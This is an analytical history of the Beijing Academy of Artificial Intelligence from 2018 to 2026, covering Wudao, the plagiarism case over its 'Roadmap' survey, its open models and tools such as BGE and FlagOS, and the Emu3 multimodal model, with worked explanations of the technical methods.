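# How the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence changed its strategy, 2018 to 2026

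## From funding scientists to building the largest model, 2018 to 2022

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), in Chinese the Zhiyuan Institute, is a government-backed, non-profit research institute in Beijing, founded in November 2018. In its first years it mostly paid university scientists to do basic research. In 2021 it announced Wudao 2.0, which it billed as the world's largest AI model. Since 2023 it has presented itself as a supplier of open models and software and as a base for robotics research.

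BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention attended by the national science minister and the mayor of Beijing. According to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018), the new institute was under the direction of the Beijing city government and of Haidian, the city's university district. Huang was a computer scientist at Peking University. ChinAI (2019), a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, reports that Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian government set up BAAI with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) describes it as a nonprofit sponsored by the ministry, the city government and the city's party committee. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also backed it, and its company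 partners included Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan, Xiaomi and Megvii, an image-recognition firm.

BAAI was the main instrument of the Zhiyuan Plan, which the ministry and the city announced the same month. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the city's science commissioner, Xu Qiang, gave the plan four tasks:

1. Build an open-source platform in Beijing and promote open-source algorithms, using public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure.
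2. Set up a high-level joint laboratory for basic questions of ethics, for collaborative research and for home-grown innovation.
3. Find, gather and train elite AI researchers.
4. Make Beijing a global hub, through cooperation among companies, universities and other institutions and through international summits.

An open-source platform is first on the list, so BAAI's later turn to open tools had some basis in its founding brief, whatever other reasons there were. Little else about the plan was made public. DigiChina found no major published document behind it and no specific goals, which makes it hard to hold BAAI accountable for carrying it out.

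### Paying the scientists

BAAI's most visible early programme funded researchers and largely let them choose their own work. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that the Zhiyuan Scholars programme would add 100 scientists a year until 2021 and give each more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year. With all 300 places filled, it would cost at least 150 million yuan annually. Huang said scholars could work on whatever they liked except topics on a "negative list", which BAAI did not publish, so outsiders cannot judge how free the choice was.

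By January 2020 BAAI had accepted 65 scholars, 47 established and 18 rising. Only four worked in the private sector. Huang thought even the youngest of the early scholars were too old, and he told the audience at BAAI's 2019 conference that Turing and Gödel had made their great contributions at 24. BAAI also ran two small centres. Zeng Yi led the one on ethics and safety, which issued the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, and Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, led the one on open data.

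After the 2019 conference, Ding questioned what BAAI was contributing. Huang had told the conference that BAAI had released Objects365, the world's largest dataset for training software to locate objects in pictures. Ding looked up the paper and found that it was Megvii's work, with Megvii's chief scientist as supervising author. The acknowledgements listed BAAI as one of three sources of support. BAAI also planned ten joint laboratories with companies, and Ding could not see why Megvii or the retailer JD.com would not simply go to a university. He offered what he called a cynical take, that this was public relations for bureaucrats, though he exempted the ethics work. He was more interested in Peng Cheng Lab, a government laboratory in Shenzhen, because it gave researchers access to large amounts of computing power.

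BAAI's output figures do little to rebut Ding. Beijing Daily credited the institute, three years after its founding, with having "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers, along with 44 patents granted. If a paper counts whenever one of its authors has a grant, the total could be that high even if BAAI added nothing except the grants, which was Ding's complaint. The staff numbers in the same article are more informative. BAAI then had 94 part-time scholars, well short of 300 (though the count may leave out people whose terms had ended), and more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers. It would not have needed that many full-time technical staff just to hand out stipends, so by then it was building something itself.

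### Wudao 1.0 and 2.0

In May 2020 the American laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an interview published as Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang said he officially started Wudao at the end of September or the beginning of October 2020, with the aim of building the largest pre-trained model. A pre-trained model learns from a huge general collection of data before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Tang had been thinking about the idea at Tsinghua since 2018.

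In March 2021, BAAI presented Wudao 1.0, a family of four models built by more than 100 scientists from several universities and institutes. Wen Yuan handled language. Wen Lan, trained on 50 million image-text pairs, matched pictures with Chinese text. Wen Su predicted the structure of biological molecules. Wen Hui was the most original because it introduced a training method called GLM. Google's BERT had learned by filling in blanks, which suits understanding, and the GPT models had learned by continuing a text, which suits writing. GLM blanks out whole stretches of text and trains the model to rebuild each one piece by piece, so that one model can learn both skills.

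Synced, a technology outlet, relayed a long list of achievements claimed for version 1.0, including that Wen Yuan matched GPT-3 on 20 Chinese language tasks. But Tang told Eye on AI that his team had not compared the Wudao system with GPT-3 because it could not get access to OpenAI's interface.

On 1 June 2021, at its annual conference, BAAI announced Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than the previous record-holder, Google's Switch Transformer. In demonstrations there, the system wrote classical Chinese poems, captioned pictures, drew pictures from descriptions and powered a "virtual idol". The training data came to 4.9 terabytes by Tang's count: a little over 1.5 of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 of English text and 2 of images. The largest model ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer and the smaller ones on ordinary hardware.

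Most reports gave the impression that a single model could do all of this. Ding and Xiao call Wudao 2.0 overhyped, mainly because it was a series of separate models, and one of them, M6, was a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. The table gives their figures for the main models in both versions.

| Model | Task | Parameters | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 1.0 | Language | 2.6 billion | 64 Nvidia V100 chips, two weeks |
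| Wen Lan 1.0 | Images and text | 1 billion | 128 Nvidia A100 chips, 7 days |
| Wen Hui 1.0 | Language | 11.3 billion | 64 V100 chips, 2.5 days |
| M6 | Images and text | 100 billion (mixture of experts) | 128 A100 chips |
| CogView | Images from text | 4 billion | 512 V100 chips |
| Wen Yuan 2.0 | Language | 11 billion, and a 198-billion mixture of experts | Not specified |
| Wen Lan 2.0 | Images and text | 5.3 billion | 112 A100 chips, 10 days |

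These training runs were small. By Ding and Xiao's figures, Wen Yuan 1.0 used roughly one five-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and CogView used about a twelfth.

BAAI claimed the world's best results on nine international benchmarks for Wudao 2.0. Its claim for CogView, an image generator, is among the better documented. CogView converts an image into tokens, joins them to the caption's tokens and learns the two as one sequence. To choose among the images it generates, it runs the process in reverse and checks how well each image predicts the caption. Tang's team reported in a paper that CogView beat OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. That result was on blurred versions of the test images, so it doesn't establish that CogView was better overall. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter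 model itself.

### What 1.75 trillion parameters bought

GPT-3 is a "dense" model: every parameter takes part in processing every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Wudao's largest model was a mixture of experts, in which each token meets only a small part of the whole. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the usual recipe. A layer of the model contains a pool of sub-networks, the experts, and one small extra network, the gate. When a token arrives, as a list of numbers $x$, the gate gives every expert a score. The layer picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores and runs $x$ through those alone. It then multiplies each expert's output by its score and adds up the results:

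$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the score of expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ is its output. Because the scores are part of the sum, training can improve the gate along with the experts. If the designers add experts and keep $k$ fixed, the parameter count rises but the computation per token barely changes.

A large pool of experts is hard to run because it does not fit on one chip. Tokens have to travel to whichever chip holds the expert they need, and the number going to each chip is unknown until the gate has scored them. With FastMoE, the software that Tang's group wrote for this, the machines first exchange token counts, then set aside memory, then send the data. FastMoE also collects all the tokens bound for one expert into a single batch, because a chip that handles them one at a time can drop below 5% of its peak speed. When FastMoE came out in March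 2021, the only other system that could train such models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software, and Google had not made that system public. FastMoE ran on ordinary graphics chips and on PyTorch, the framework most researchers already used. Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called FastMoE the key to breaking a foreign technical bottleneck.

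To test whether the extra parameters helped, He and colleagues trained two versions of a small GPT model on eight chips for 70 hours. One was dense. The other had 96 experts in each layer and used two per token, and the team halved the inner width of each expert so that both versions did almost the same amount of arithmetic per token. The dense version got through its training steps about three times as fast because it didn't have to move tokens between chips, yet the mixture of experts reached a lower prediction error in the same time. This is decent evidence for the method at small scale, but it doesn't show much about how the method performs with trillions of parameters. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), which described a competing system seven months after the Wudao 2.0 launch, noted that results from large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available.

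The nearest thing to a specification of the big model comes from Tang's own group. According to Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, the team took a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts to reach 1.75 trillion. The group did not give the number of experts per token, but those two totals are enough for an estimate. Suppose each expert is the same size as the part of the original model that it copies. Then one full set of expert parameters comes to about 3.6 billion, and the shared remainder to about 1.2 billion. With one expert per token, 4.8 billion parameters are at work. With two, it is about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion every time. So a model with ten times GPT-3's parameters probably did about a twentieth of GPT-3's computation per token, or less, and would have had to consult some 48 experts at once to draw level. (The whole training bill also depends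 on how much text the model went through, and there is no public figure for that.)

The 1.75 trillion parameters were real, and the small test suggests that they helped somewhat. But Tsinghua KEG states that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models of the same size, and the group chose a dense model when it planned its next large model in December 2021.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the team trained the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Tang told Eye on AI that in a separate test in June 2021, his team ran a model with 100 trillion parameters to prove that it could be done, but did not train it to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. Tang said BAAI had published more than 20 smaller models based on Wudao but did not host the largest one because hosting was too expensive. Instead, partner companies in China copied it onto hard disks and took it away. Some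 of the code also stayed closed because it would run only on the supercomputer.

### A power plant, and a Chinese OpenAI

BAAI's leaders described Wudao as infrastructure. Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman, said that BAAI was building "a power plant for the future of AI", with data as the fuel. In Hua's account, he added that large models would supply every AI application through something like an electricity grid. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, a report for the technology outlet PingWest, gives Huang's more commercial reason for concentrating on size: however many models there are, "it's the biggest, best performing few that eventually get commercialized". For 2022, BAAI planned to gather its interfaces into one platform that it might charge for, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

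Du thought that BAAI plainly saw itself as "the OpenAI of China", and joked that its senior people could not talk for five minutes without mentioning the American laboratory. The two were similar in 2021. Both did basic research aimed at artificial general intelligence, and both trained enormous models whose size brought publicity, which helped with hiring and business. Du distinguished them by their funding, which was private for OpenAI and largely public for BAAI. Tang spoke more modestly than BAAI had at the launch. He described a first stage of following GPT-3 and DALL-E, a second of building something comparable, and a third, which he called ambitious, of building the best.

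Some observers went beyond the OpenAI comparison and called BAAI a national champion, meaning an organisation that a state backs to match foreign rivals. The label has some basis. The state-run Global Times presented Wudao 2.0 as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned that OpenAI's refusal to serve China could become a "technological blockade" and who thought BAAI had a "duty" to release its own language models.

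BAAI itself fits the label of national champion less well than the rhetoric does. It is probably best described as a city institute with a national role. City and district governments direct it, and its stated goals were partly municipal. It aimed to be among the world's top three AI institutes within a decade and to put Beijing among the top three AI cities by 2028. The state did not pick a single winner either, as Zhejiang province and the city of Shenzhen had their own laboratories with much the same job. A champion would also normally keep its best work to itself, whereas BAAI gave its largest model to partners. Clark (2022) similarly observed in *Import AI 290* that BAAI's models would spread through China's AI sector more evenly than a private laboratory's, because BAAI had such close ties to both government and universities.

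Wudao only partly answered Ding's question from 2019. By 2023 he and Xiao judged BAAI perhaps the most prominent of China's three main state-sponsored laboratories, and they credited all three with pooling people, money and computing power in a way that ordinary research grants had not. Four years earlier, Ding had found computing power lacking at BAAI. It remained unclear how much of the model development was BAAI's, and Ding and Xiao do not list it among the developers of Wen Lan or M6. When Tang's Tsinghua group wanted to train a dense model of 130 billion parameters and give it away, it found no organisation willing to sponsor the whole project until April 2022, when Zhipu.AI, a start-up close to the Wudao team, supplied the chips. BAAI mostly contributed by bringing together researchers from other institutions, and this went publicly wrong in the same month.

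### The "Roadmap" plagiarism case

On 26 March 2022 BAAI and its partners posted *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a survey with nearly 100 authors. It runs to about 200 pages and covers sixteen topics, from training data to protein research. Ding and Xiao think it was a response to a similar survey that Stanford researchers had published the year before. Clark read it as the kind of statement of intent one would expect from Microsoft or Google.

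On 8 April, three days after Clark's newsletter came out, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini published evidence that parts of the survey were copied. One of his co-authors had noticed that some of its sentences came from their own paper on finding duplicate text in training data. In *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, Carlini (2022) used the tools from that paper to compare the survey with nearly all the papers accepted at the leading conferences. He counted only runs of ten or more words that appeared in exactly one earlier paper, which rules out stock phrases, and left out cases in which an author had reused their own text. He found passages copied from at least a dozen other papers.

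Carlini objected that a survey is worth reading for how it reorganises a field, which copied paragraphs don't do. He did not accuse anyone of stealing results. Four days later, alarmed by the attention, he asked people not to start a witch hunt. He wrote that about 1% of accepted papers contained a higher share of copied text than this one, and that with 100 authors anything could have happened. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students and given some of them as little as a week for a whole section. Ding and Xiao saw the affair as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate so many collaborators and check the quality of their work.

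BAAI admitted wrongdoing in a statement and passed the matter to outside experts for investigation, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone, which Ding and Xiao cite. Sha Yuan, the survey's first author, withdrew it on 20 April, less than four weeks after posting it.

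## From one flagship model to open-source tools, 2022 to 2026

When BAAI withdrew its survey of big models in April 2022, the company Zhipu was already paying for the next big model, GLM-130B. Tang's group at Tsinghua had turned to Zhipu for the chips to train it, and within about a year other Wudao researchers had started companies too. BAAI went on training models, but from 2023 it mainly offered things for other people to build with: small models anyone could download, training data, tests, and software for running models on chips from many manufacturers.

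### Who left, and when

*AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview with BAAI's current president by 贝壳财经, the Beijing News's finance desk, credits the institute with incubating Zhipu, Moonshot AI, ModelBest and the robotics firm Galbot, among others. Their founders, Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Liu Zhiyuan and Wang He, had all taken part in BAAI projects, but the dates only partly support the word "incubated".

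Zhipu's relationship to BAAI is less clear. According to TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025), Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019 and turned to large language models in 2020. Tang started Wudao that autumn, so the company is older than the project. In its draft listing document, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), Zhipu also gives 2019 as its founding year. It describes the 2021 GLM framework as its own and as China's first "proprietary" framework for pre-trained large models, although BAAI had presented GLM in March 2021 as part of Wudao 1.0. Tang was a Tsinghua professor, had led a BAAI centre and had founded a company, so it is probably impossible to tell which of the three organisations GLM belonged to.

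ModelBest (2022) and Moonshot (2023) fit BAAI's account better. Both came after Wudao 2.0, and their founders had worked on Wudao. ModelBest's Liu worked on the language model Wen Yuan, and Moonshot's Yang co-authored the GLM paper. It is less clear what BAAI gave them beyond that experience. In *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, a South China Morning Post report, Jiang (2024) makes the more modest claim that a number of Wudao researchers now lead start-ups, which can safely be said of all three companies.

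BAAI has rivals for the credit for Zhipu's success. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, 數碼港 (2026), the Hong Kong technology park Cyberport, presented the listing as a result of its own work as an "AI accelerator". The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) treated it as a success for Beijing. The city's reaction matters more here because the city sponsors BAAI and loses nothing if a start-up takes BAAI's best researchers but stays in Beijing.

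The listing also gives an idea of how much money BAAI would have had to match. Zhipu raised HK$4.3 billion and earmarked 70% of it for research on large models, well over ten times what the Zhiyuan Scholars programme would have cost per year with every place filled.

### Universities cannot, companies will not

BAAI's leaders cite a rule to explain what they work on. *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, summarises a newspaper interview in which Huang described BAAI's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". He called incubating companies a by-product. Wang Zhongyuan repeated the rule in November 2026 and added that once a project is mature enough to suit a company, BAAI hands it to the market.

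Wang became president in 2024, and Huang is now chairman. Wang had spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia and was later a vice-president at a large internet company. He told 贝壳财经 that BAAI "does face resource constraints" and that he had learned to let go of the idea that talented people must stay. In its early years BAAI was very like OpenAI, a non-profit whose president answered to a board. OpenAI then became a commercial company, while BAAI let companies form around it, which Wang calls the "Zhiyuan model".

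Wang also said that the incubated firms bring BAAI new research money. He gave no amounts, so the income could be large or small. Even a small income weakens his contrast with OpenAI a little, because BAAI now has a financial interest in how well some companies do.

The evidence suggests that the rule mostly justified the change of direction afterwards rather than causing it. In 2021 Huang was arguing that the biggest few models would be the ones to reach the market, and BAAI was planning a platform that it might charge for, so it was planning to do what companies do. Wudao arguably fit the rule when Tang began it and stopped fitting it once companies arrived, since in 2020 hardly any Chinese company was training such models and no university could afford to. But Alibaba was already a partner in M6, one of the Wudao 2.0 models, so by the time of the launch it was doubtful that companies would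 not do this work.

BAAI kept building large models after companies began making them. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) describes Tele-FLM, which BAAI trained with the state-owned operator China Telecom. The operator's involvement shows that companies were willing to do this kind of work. The three versions were dense models with 52 billion, 102 billion and one trillion parameters. The team used 112 servers of Nvidia A800 chips for four months and saved computation by growing smaller models into larger ones instead of training each from scratch. BAAI said this took 9% of the computation usual in the industry, and it advertised the largest version as "low-carbon".

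Staffing and funding explain the timing better. By April 2022 Zhipu was supplying the chips, and the researchers who knew how to use them were leaving. Wang can't have started the turn to tools either, because BAAI's first open toolkit appeared the year before he arrived. The rule seems to have helped more in deciding what to do next, and an open-source platform had always been the first task in the Zhiyuan Plan.

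### Aquila and FlagOpen

Most of what the AI industry calls open source is "open weights", meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters but may keep the training data and code private. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that users can download such a model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job), and run it on their own servers, which matters if their data is sensitive. They may not know enough about how it was made to rebuild it.

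BAAI's first big release of this kind was Aquila, a family of Chinese-English language models launched in June 2023, starting at 7 billion parameters. BAAI released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use. The 7-billion-parameter version was a 250th of the size of Wudao 2.0, but because it was dense, it probably used about as much computation per token as the largest Wudao model. It was also far easier to distribute than Wudao, which BAAI's partners had carried away on hard disks, and anyone with a good graphics card could run it.

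FlagOpen, also from 2023, accompanies the models with training and data tools, a testing system called FlagEval and software for different chips. BAAI wanted it to become "the Linux of the large model era". By June 2024 it included 57 datasets. One of them, IndustryCorpus, had 3.4 terabytes of Chinese and English text sorted into 18 industries, and BAAI trained a medical model on part of it to show how it could be used. By that month, users had downloaded the models 47.55 million times, far more than the code (510,000) or the datasets (fewer than 90,000).

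### BGE and how embeddings learn

Much of the demand was for a far simpler kind of model. BGE, short for BAAI General Embedding, turns a text into an embedding rather than generating new text. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the large version) that lies close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. A search system computes the embeddings of all its documents in advance. It then embeds each incoming question and fetches the documents with the nearest embeddings, even if they share no words with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system passes those documents to a language model, which can answer from them instead of from what it learned in training.

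"Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists. For lists of length 1 it is just the sum of the products of matching entries. Take a query at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and two documents at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0)$:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96 \qquad 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$$

The system would return the first document. Training has to arrange the space so that the first document really is the right one.

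Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *C-Pack*, describe how BAAI did this in three stages. First they trained a network to squeeze a damaged text into one embedding from which a weak decoder could restore the original. The text came from the Wudao corpus, so BGE inherited some of the flagship's data. Next came contrastive training on 100 million pairs of related texts, such as a title and its article or a question and its answer. For a text $p$ with true partner $q$ and a set $Q'$ of wrong partners, training tries to make this loss small:

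$$\text{loss} = -\log P(q), \qquad P(q) = \frac{\exp(s_q/\tau)}{\exp(s_q/\tau) + \sum_{q' \in Q'} \exp(s_{q'}/\tau)}$$

$P(q)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right partner. It depends on $s_q$ and $s_{q'}$, the similarities of $p$ to the right partner and to each wrong one, and on the temperature $\tau$, which sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. With $\tau = 0.1$ in the example, the document with a similarity of 0.96 gets a probability of 97.3%. The loss is 0.03 if that document is the right one, but 3.63 if the right one is the document at 0.6, in which case training moves the embeddings a lot.

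Picking the right document is easy when there is only one wrong one. Xiao and colleagues took their wrong partners from the other pairs in the same batch, which takes almost no extra computation, and made the batch as large as 19,200 pairs. Suppose the query above faced 19,199 wrong documents, all with a similarity of 0.6. The right one would then get a probability of about 0.2%, so a similarity of 0.96, which was nearly good enough against one wrong document, would be far too low. The harder test especially helped search. As the batch grew from 256 to 19,200 pairs, the retrieval score rose from 57.25 to 63.90, although the score for grouping texts fell by almost two points.

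The last stage used about 838,000 higher-quality pairs, most of them labeled by humans. The team added a short instruction to each query to indicate the task and gave each pair one deliberately difficult wrong answer.

On C-MTEB, a benchmark of 35 Chinese datasets, the large BGE model averaged 63.96, compared with 53.02 for OpenAI's embedding model and 58.84 for the best earlier rival. These scores may overstate BGE's advantage, because the same team built the benchmark and the model, and the labelled pairs used in the last stage of training came partly from well-known Chinese datasets like those in the benchmark. Before that stage, BGE scored 59.00, barely ahead of the best earlier rival. It led the next model by 1.1 points on MTEB, an English benchmark that BAAI had not built. Pre-training on the Wudao text also made little difference. When the team replaced its pre-trained network with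 an ordinary Chinese one, the average before the last stage fell by only 0.38.

BGE was popular anyway. BAAI published the training pairs, recipe and benchmark along with the weights, much more than an open-weights release requires. The licence also allowed free commercial use. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had recorded more than 20 million BGE downloads by April 2024. LangChain and LlamaIndex, the common toolkits for building search into chatbots, support it, and Synced lists Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Microsoft and Amazon among the cloud companies that offer it to customers. The scores above are old, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding models overtook BGE on the multilingual version of MTEB in June 2025, though many systems still use BGE.

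### FlagOS

BAAI launched FlagOS in 2024 because other chipmakers lagged behind Nvidia in the software needed to run AI models. A model consists of operators, which are standard calculations such as multiplying two matrices, and each chip needs its own fast version of every operator. It also needs a compiler to translate the operators' code into the chip's instructions, and a communication library to move data between chips, since large models run on many at once. Nvidia supplies all of this for its own chips through CUDA, its programming platform. Other chipmakers have to build their own, and there are many of them in China, where US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips. BAAI itself has been on the US Entity List since 2025.

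FlagOS puts one shared layer between models and chips. Suppose 10 models have to run on 32 chips. Porting each model to each chip separately would take $10 \times 32 = 320$ ports. With a shared layer, each model and each chip needs one adapter, for a total of $10 + 32 = 42$. According to *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), a report by Leiphone (雷峰网), FlagOS 2.1 supported 32 chips from 18 makers in June 2026. Its compiler worked with chips from all 18 makers, and its communication library worked with chips from 12.

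The saving is smaller than 320 to 42 suggests, because an operator that runs on a chip doesn't necessarily run fast on it. 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), the announcement of the next version, reports that BAAI's AI tool for writing operators produced 765 new ones in a quarter. Of these, 416 gave accurate results on at least five Chinese chips and reached 80% of the speed of the makers' own versions. The other 46% did not, so someone still has to tune them for each chip or leave them slow.

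FlagOS brings the largest gains on chips whose existing software is weakest. When the FlagOS team optimised a DeepSeek model, each user received output 18% to 20% faster on Nvidia's H100 and 83% to 92% faster on the 810E, a chip from T-Head. On Huawei's older Ascend 910B, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash handled about twice as many tokens per second as before. According to the announcement, running the model there also costs 19% to 28% less than the commercial price. That calculation counts only machine rental, and it assumes that the machines run at full load and can reuse 93% of the input from earlier requests.

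In *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华* (高, 2026), Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, said that leading model developers used to need a separate team for each chipmaker. She said a small community team can now fit one model to 12 chips, and a chipmaker can connect its hardware to the main software frameworks with one or two engineers in two to three weeks. She conceded that the industry has no standard way to measure the labour saved. She said the main obstacle is that few people outside a small circle know FlagOS exists, and many Chinese developers stick to CUDA out of habit.

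FlagOS fits BAAI's rule better than anything else in this period. A chipmaker has little reason to pay for software that helps its competitors just as much, and a university would struggle to keep 1,454 operators up to date. BGE fits the rule badly because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make embedding models.

### A billion downloads

At its June 2026 conference, BAAI reported more than 200 open models and over a billion total downloads, up from 47.55 million downloads two years earlier. Jiang compared a rounded version of that older figure with 1.2 million downloads for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison favors BAAI because its total covered everything it had released over several years, while Llama 3 had been out for about two months.

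The figure of a billion downloads is BAAI's own. The best outside check is Hugging Face's count of 20 million for BGE, but it covers only the early part, when those downloads were already more than 40% of BAAI's total in mid-2024. Download counters record file requests, not people. A company that starts a hundred servers may download the same small model a hundred times, and a researcher who tries a model once and deletes it counts as much as a hospital that uses it every day. Embedding models are small and run inside automated systems, so they probably get many repeat downloads. FlagOS had 375,000 downloads in June 2026, less than 0.05% of the billion. The October announcement reports a fourfold rise, which would still leave FlagOS with far fewer downloads than the models.

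Chinese companies' totals are larger. *潮声丨开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？* (吴, 周 and colleagues, 2026) reports Alibaba's figures for its Qwen family: more than 470 open models, 4 billion downloads and 330,000 models derived from them by others. Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's work in Asia, told DeepTech that the number of derivatives probably needs breaking down before anyone relies on it (*对话前Hugging Face王铁震*, 2026). China's industry ministry puts downloads of all Chinese open models above 10 billion. If all these counts work the same way, which is uncertain, BAAI accounts for up to a tenth of the national total, a large share for a non-profit.

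BAAI is not a leading developer of language models. The largest open model in the world in November 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, whose founder once worked on Wudao, the project with which BAAI had sought the same record. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) credits the prominent model releases to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other companies, and places BAAI among the research institutes that moved effort into tools, testing and data. It presents this shift as part of what followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. R1 may explain the scale of the shift, but BAAI had started FlagOpen two years earlier.

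BAAI now does much of its work on other people's models. On 13 August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, well above Wudao 2.0's 1.75 trillion. 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that the FlagOS community had the model running the same day on chips from nine makers, including Nvidia and Huawei.

Demand for this sort of help is likely to grow, because the best open models have become too big for most people to run. Wang Tiezhen pointed out that in 2022 a gaming card could run a leading image generator, while some of today's language models won't fit on a server with eight H100s. In May 2026 he left Hugging Face for Inferact, a company founded by the core developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, to make open models easier to use. FlagOS plugs into vLLM, so the two are not simply competitors.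 But companies are evidently willing to do part of this work, and under its own rule BAAI should eventually leave that part to them.

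## From language to images, video and robots, 2024 to 2026

BAAI's tools mostly serve language models that other organisations built, but in its own models BAAI has moved away from language. In June 2026, Leiphone (雷峰网) reported, BAAI said it had forecast at its 2024 conference that AI would move from language models to multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, and then to world models, which predict how a situation will change. BAAI gave this account two years after the conference, but its releases since 2024 follow that order. Yann LeCun of Meta had already set out his version of world models at the 2023 conference, so the idea was not BAAI's own.

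BAAI calls the newer models Wujie. The family more likely dates from June 2025, although 雷峰网 dates it to the 2024 conference. Its first model, Emu3, came out in September 2024, after that conference, and Emu3's technical report doesn't use the name. The earliest use seems to be from June 2025, when The Express Tribune's *Beijing launches AI ‘RoboBrain’ to power next generation of humanoid robots* (2025) listed Emu3 as part of a "Wujie model suite". BAAI probably gave Emu3 the name after releasing it.

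### Emu3: pictures as tokens

Most image and video generators in 2024 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Models that answer questions about pictures usually joined a separate image encoder to a language model. *Emu3* (Wang Xinlong, Zhang Xiaosong and colleagues, 2024) replaced both designs with a single 8-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next token. CogView had done much the same for still images in 2021, so this was partly a return to an older idea from Wudao, extended to video and question answering.

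A separate network, the tokenizer, first turns images into symbols. It divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid and represents each cell with one of 32,768 codes, which makes 4,096 tokens. Four frames of video also take 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses across time as well. Each token takes 15 bits, so the whole image comes to about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth the size of the raw pixels, and the main model receives none of the detail that the tokenizer drops.

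The team then arranged the tokens like a document, with a caption first, then a line of plain text giving the resolution (and, for video, the frame rate and length), then the visual tokens. This order trains the model to generate images and video from text. In part of the data, the team moved the caption to the end, which trains the model to describe images and video.

Training goes through each sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and tries to make this loss small:

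$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t w_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$P$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens, which are so numerous that they would otherwise dominate the loss. A model that had learned nothing about images would give each code a probability of 1/32,768, for a loss of 10.4 per visual token before weighting. It can reduce that loss only by learning what tends to appear side by side in images and, in video, what tends to happen next.

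Emu3 generates a picture by producing visual tokens one by one, which a decoder turns into pixels. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, which take 122,880 tokens. Emu3 can handle up to 131,072 tokens at a time, which probably explains why its clips last five seconds.

Three people judged each model's images for 100 prompts, and rated Emu3 above SDXL, a well-known open diffusion model, and roughly level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image matches its prompt, Emu3 scored 0.66, against 0.67 for DALL-E 3, 0.55 for SDXL and 0.74 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3. GPT-4V had expanded the short prompts for Emu3 and DALL-E 3 but not for SDXL, which may explain part of Emu3's lead over SDXL. In video, Emu3 came fifth of 14 models on the VBench benchmark, with the most movement and the lowest score for human actions. It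 beat LLaVA-1.6, which joins separate vision and language models, on the average of twelve picture-understanding tests, though it lost on several of them. The team also found that Emu3 could extend two seconds of real video by eight more. This ability was the closest to a world model, but the team showed only examples of it, without scores.

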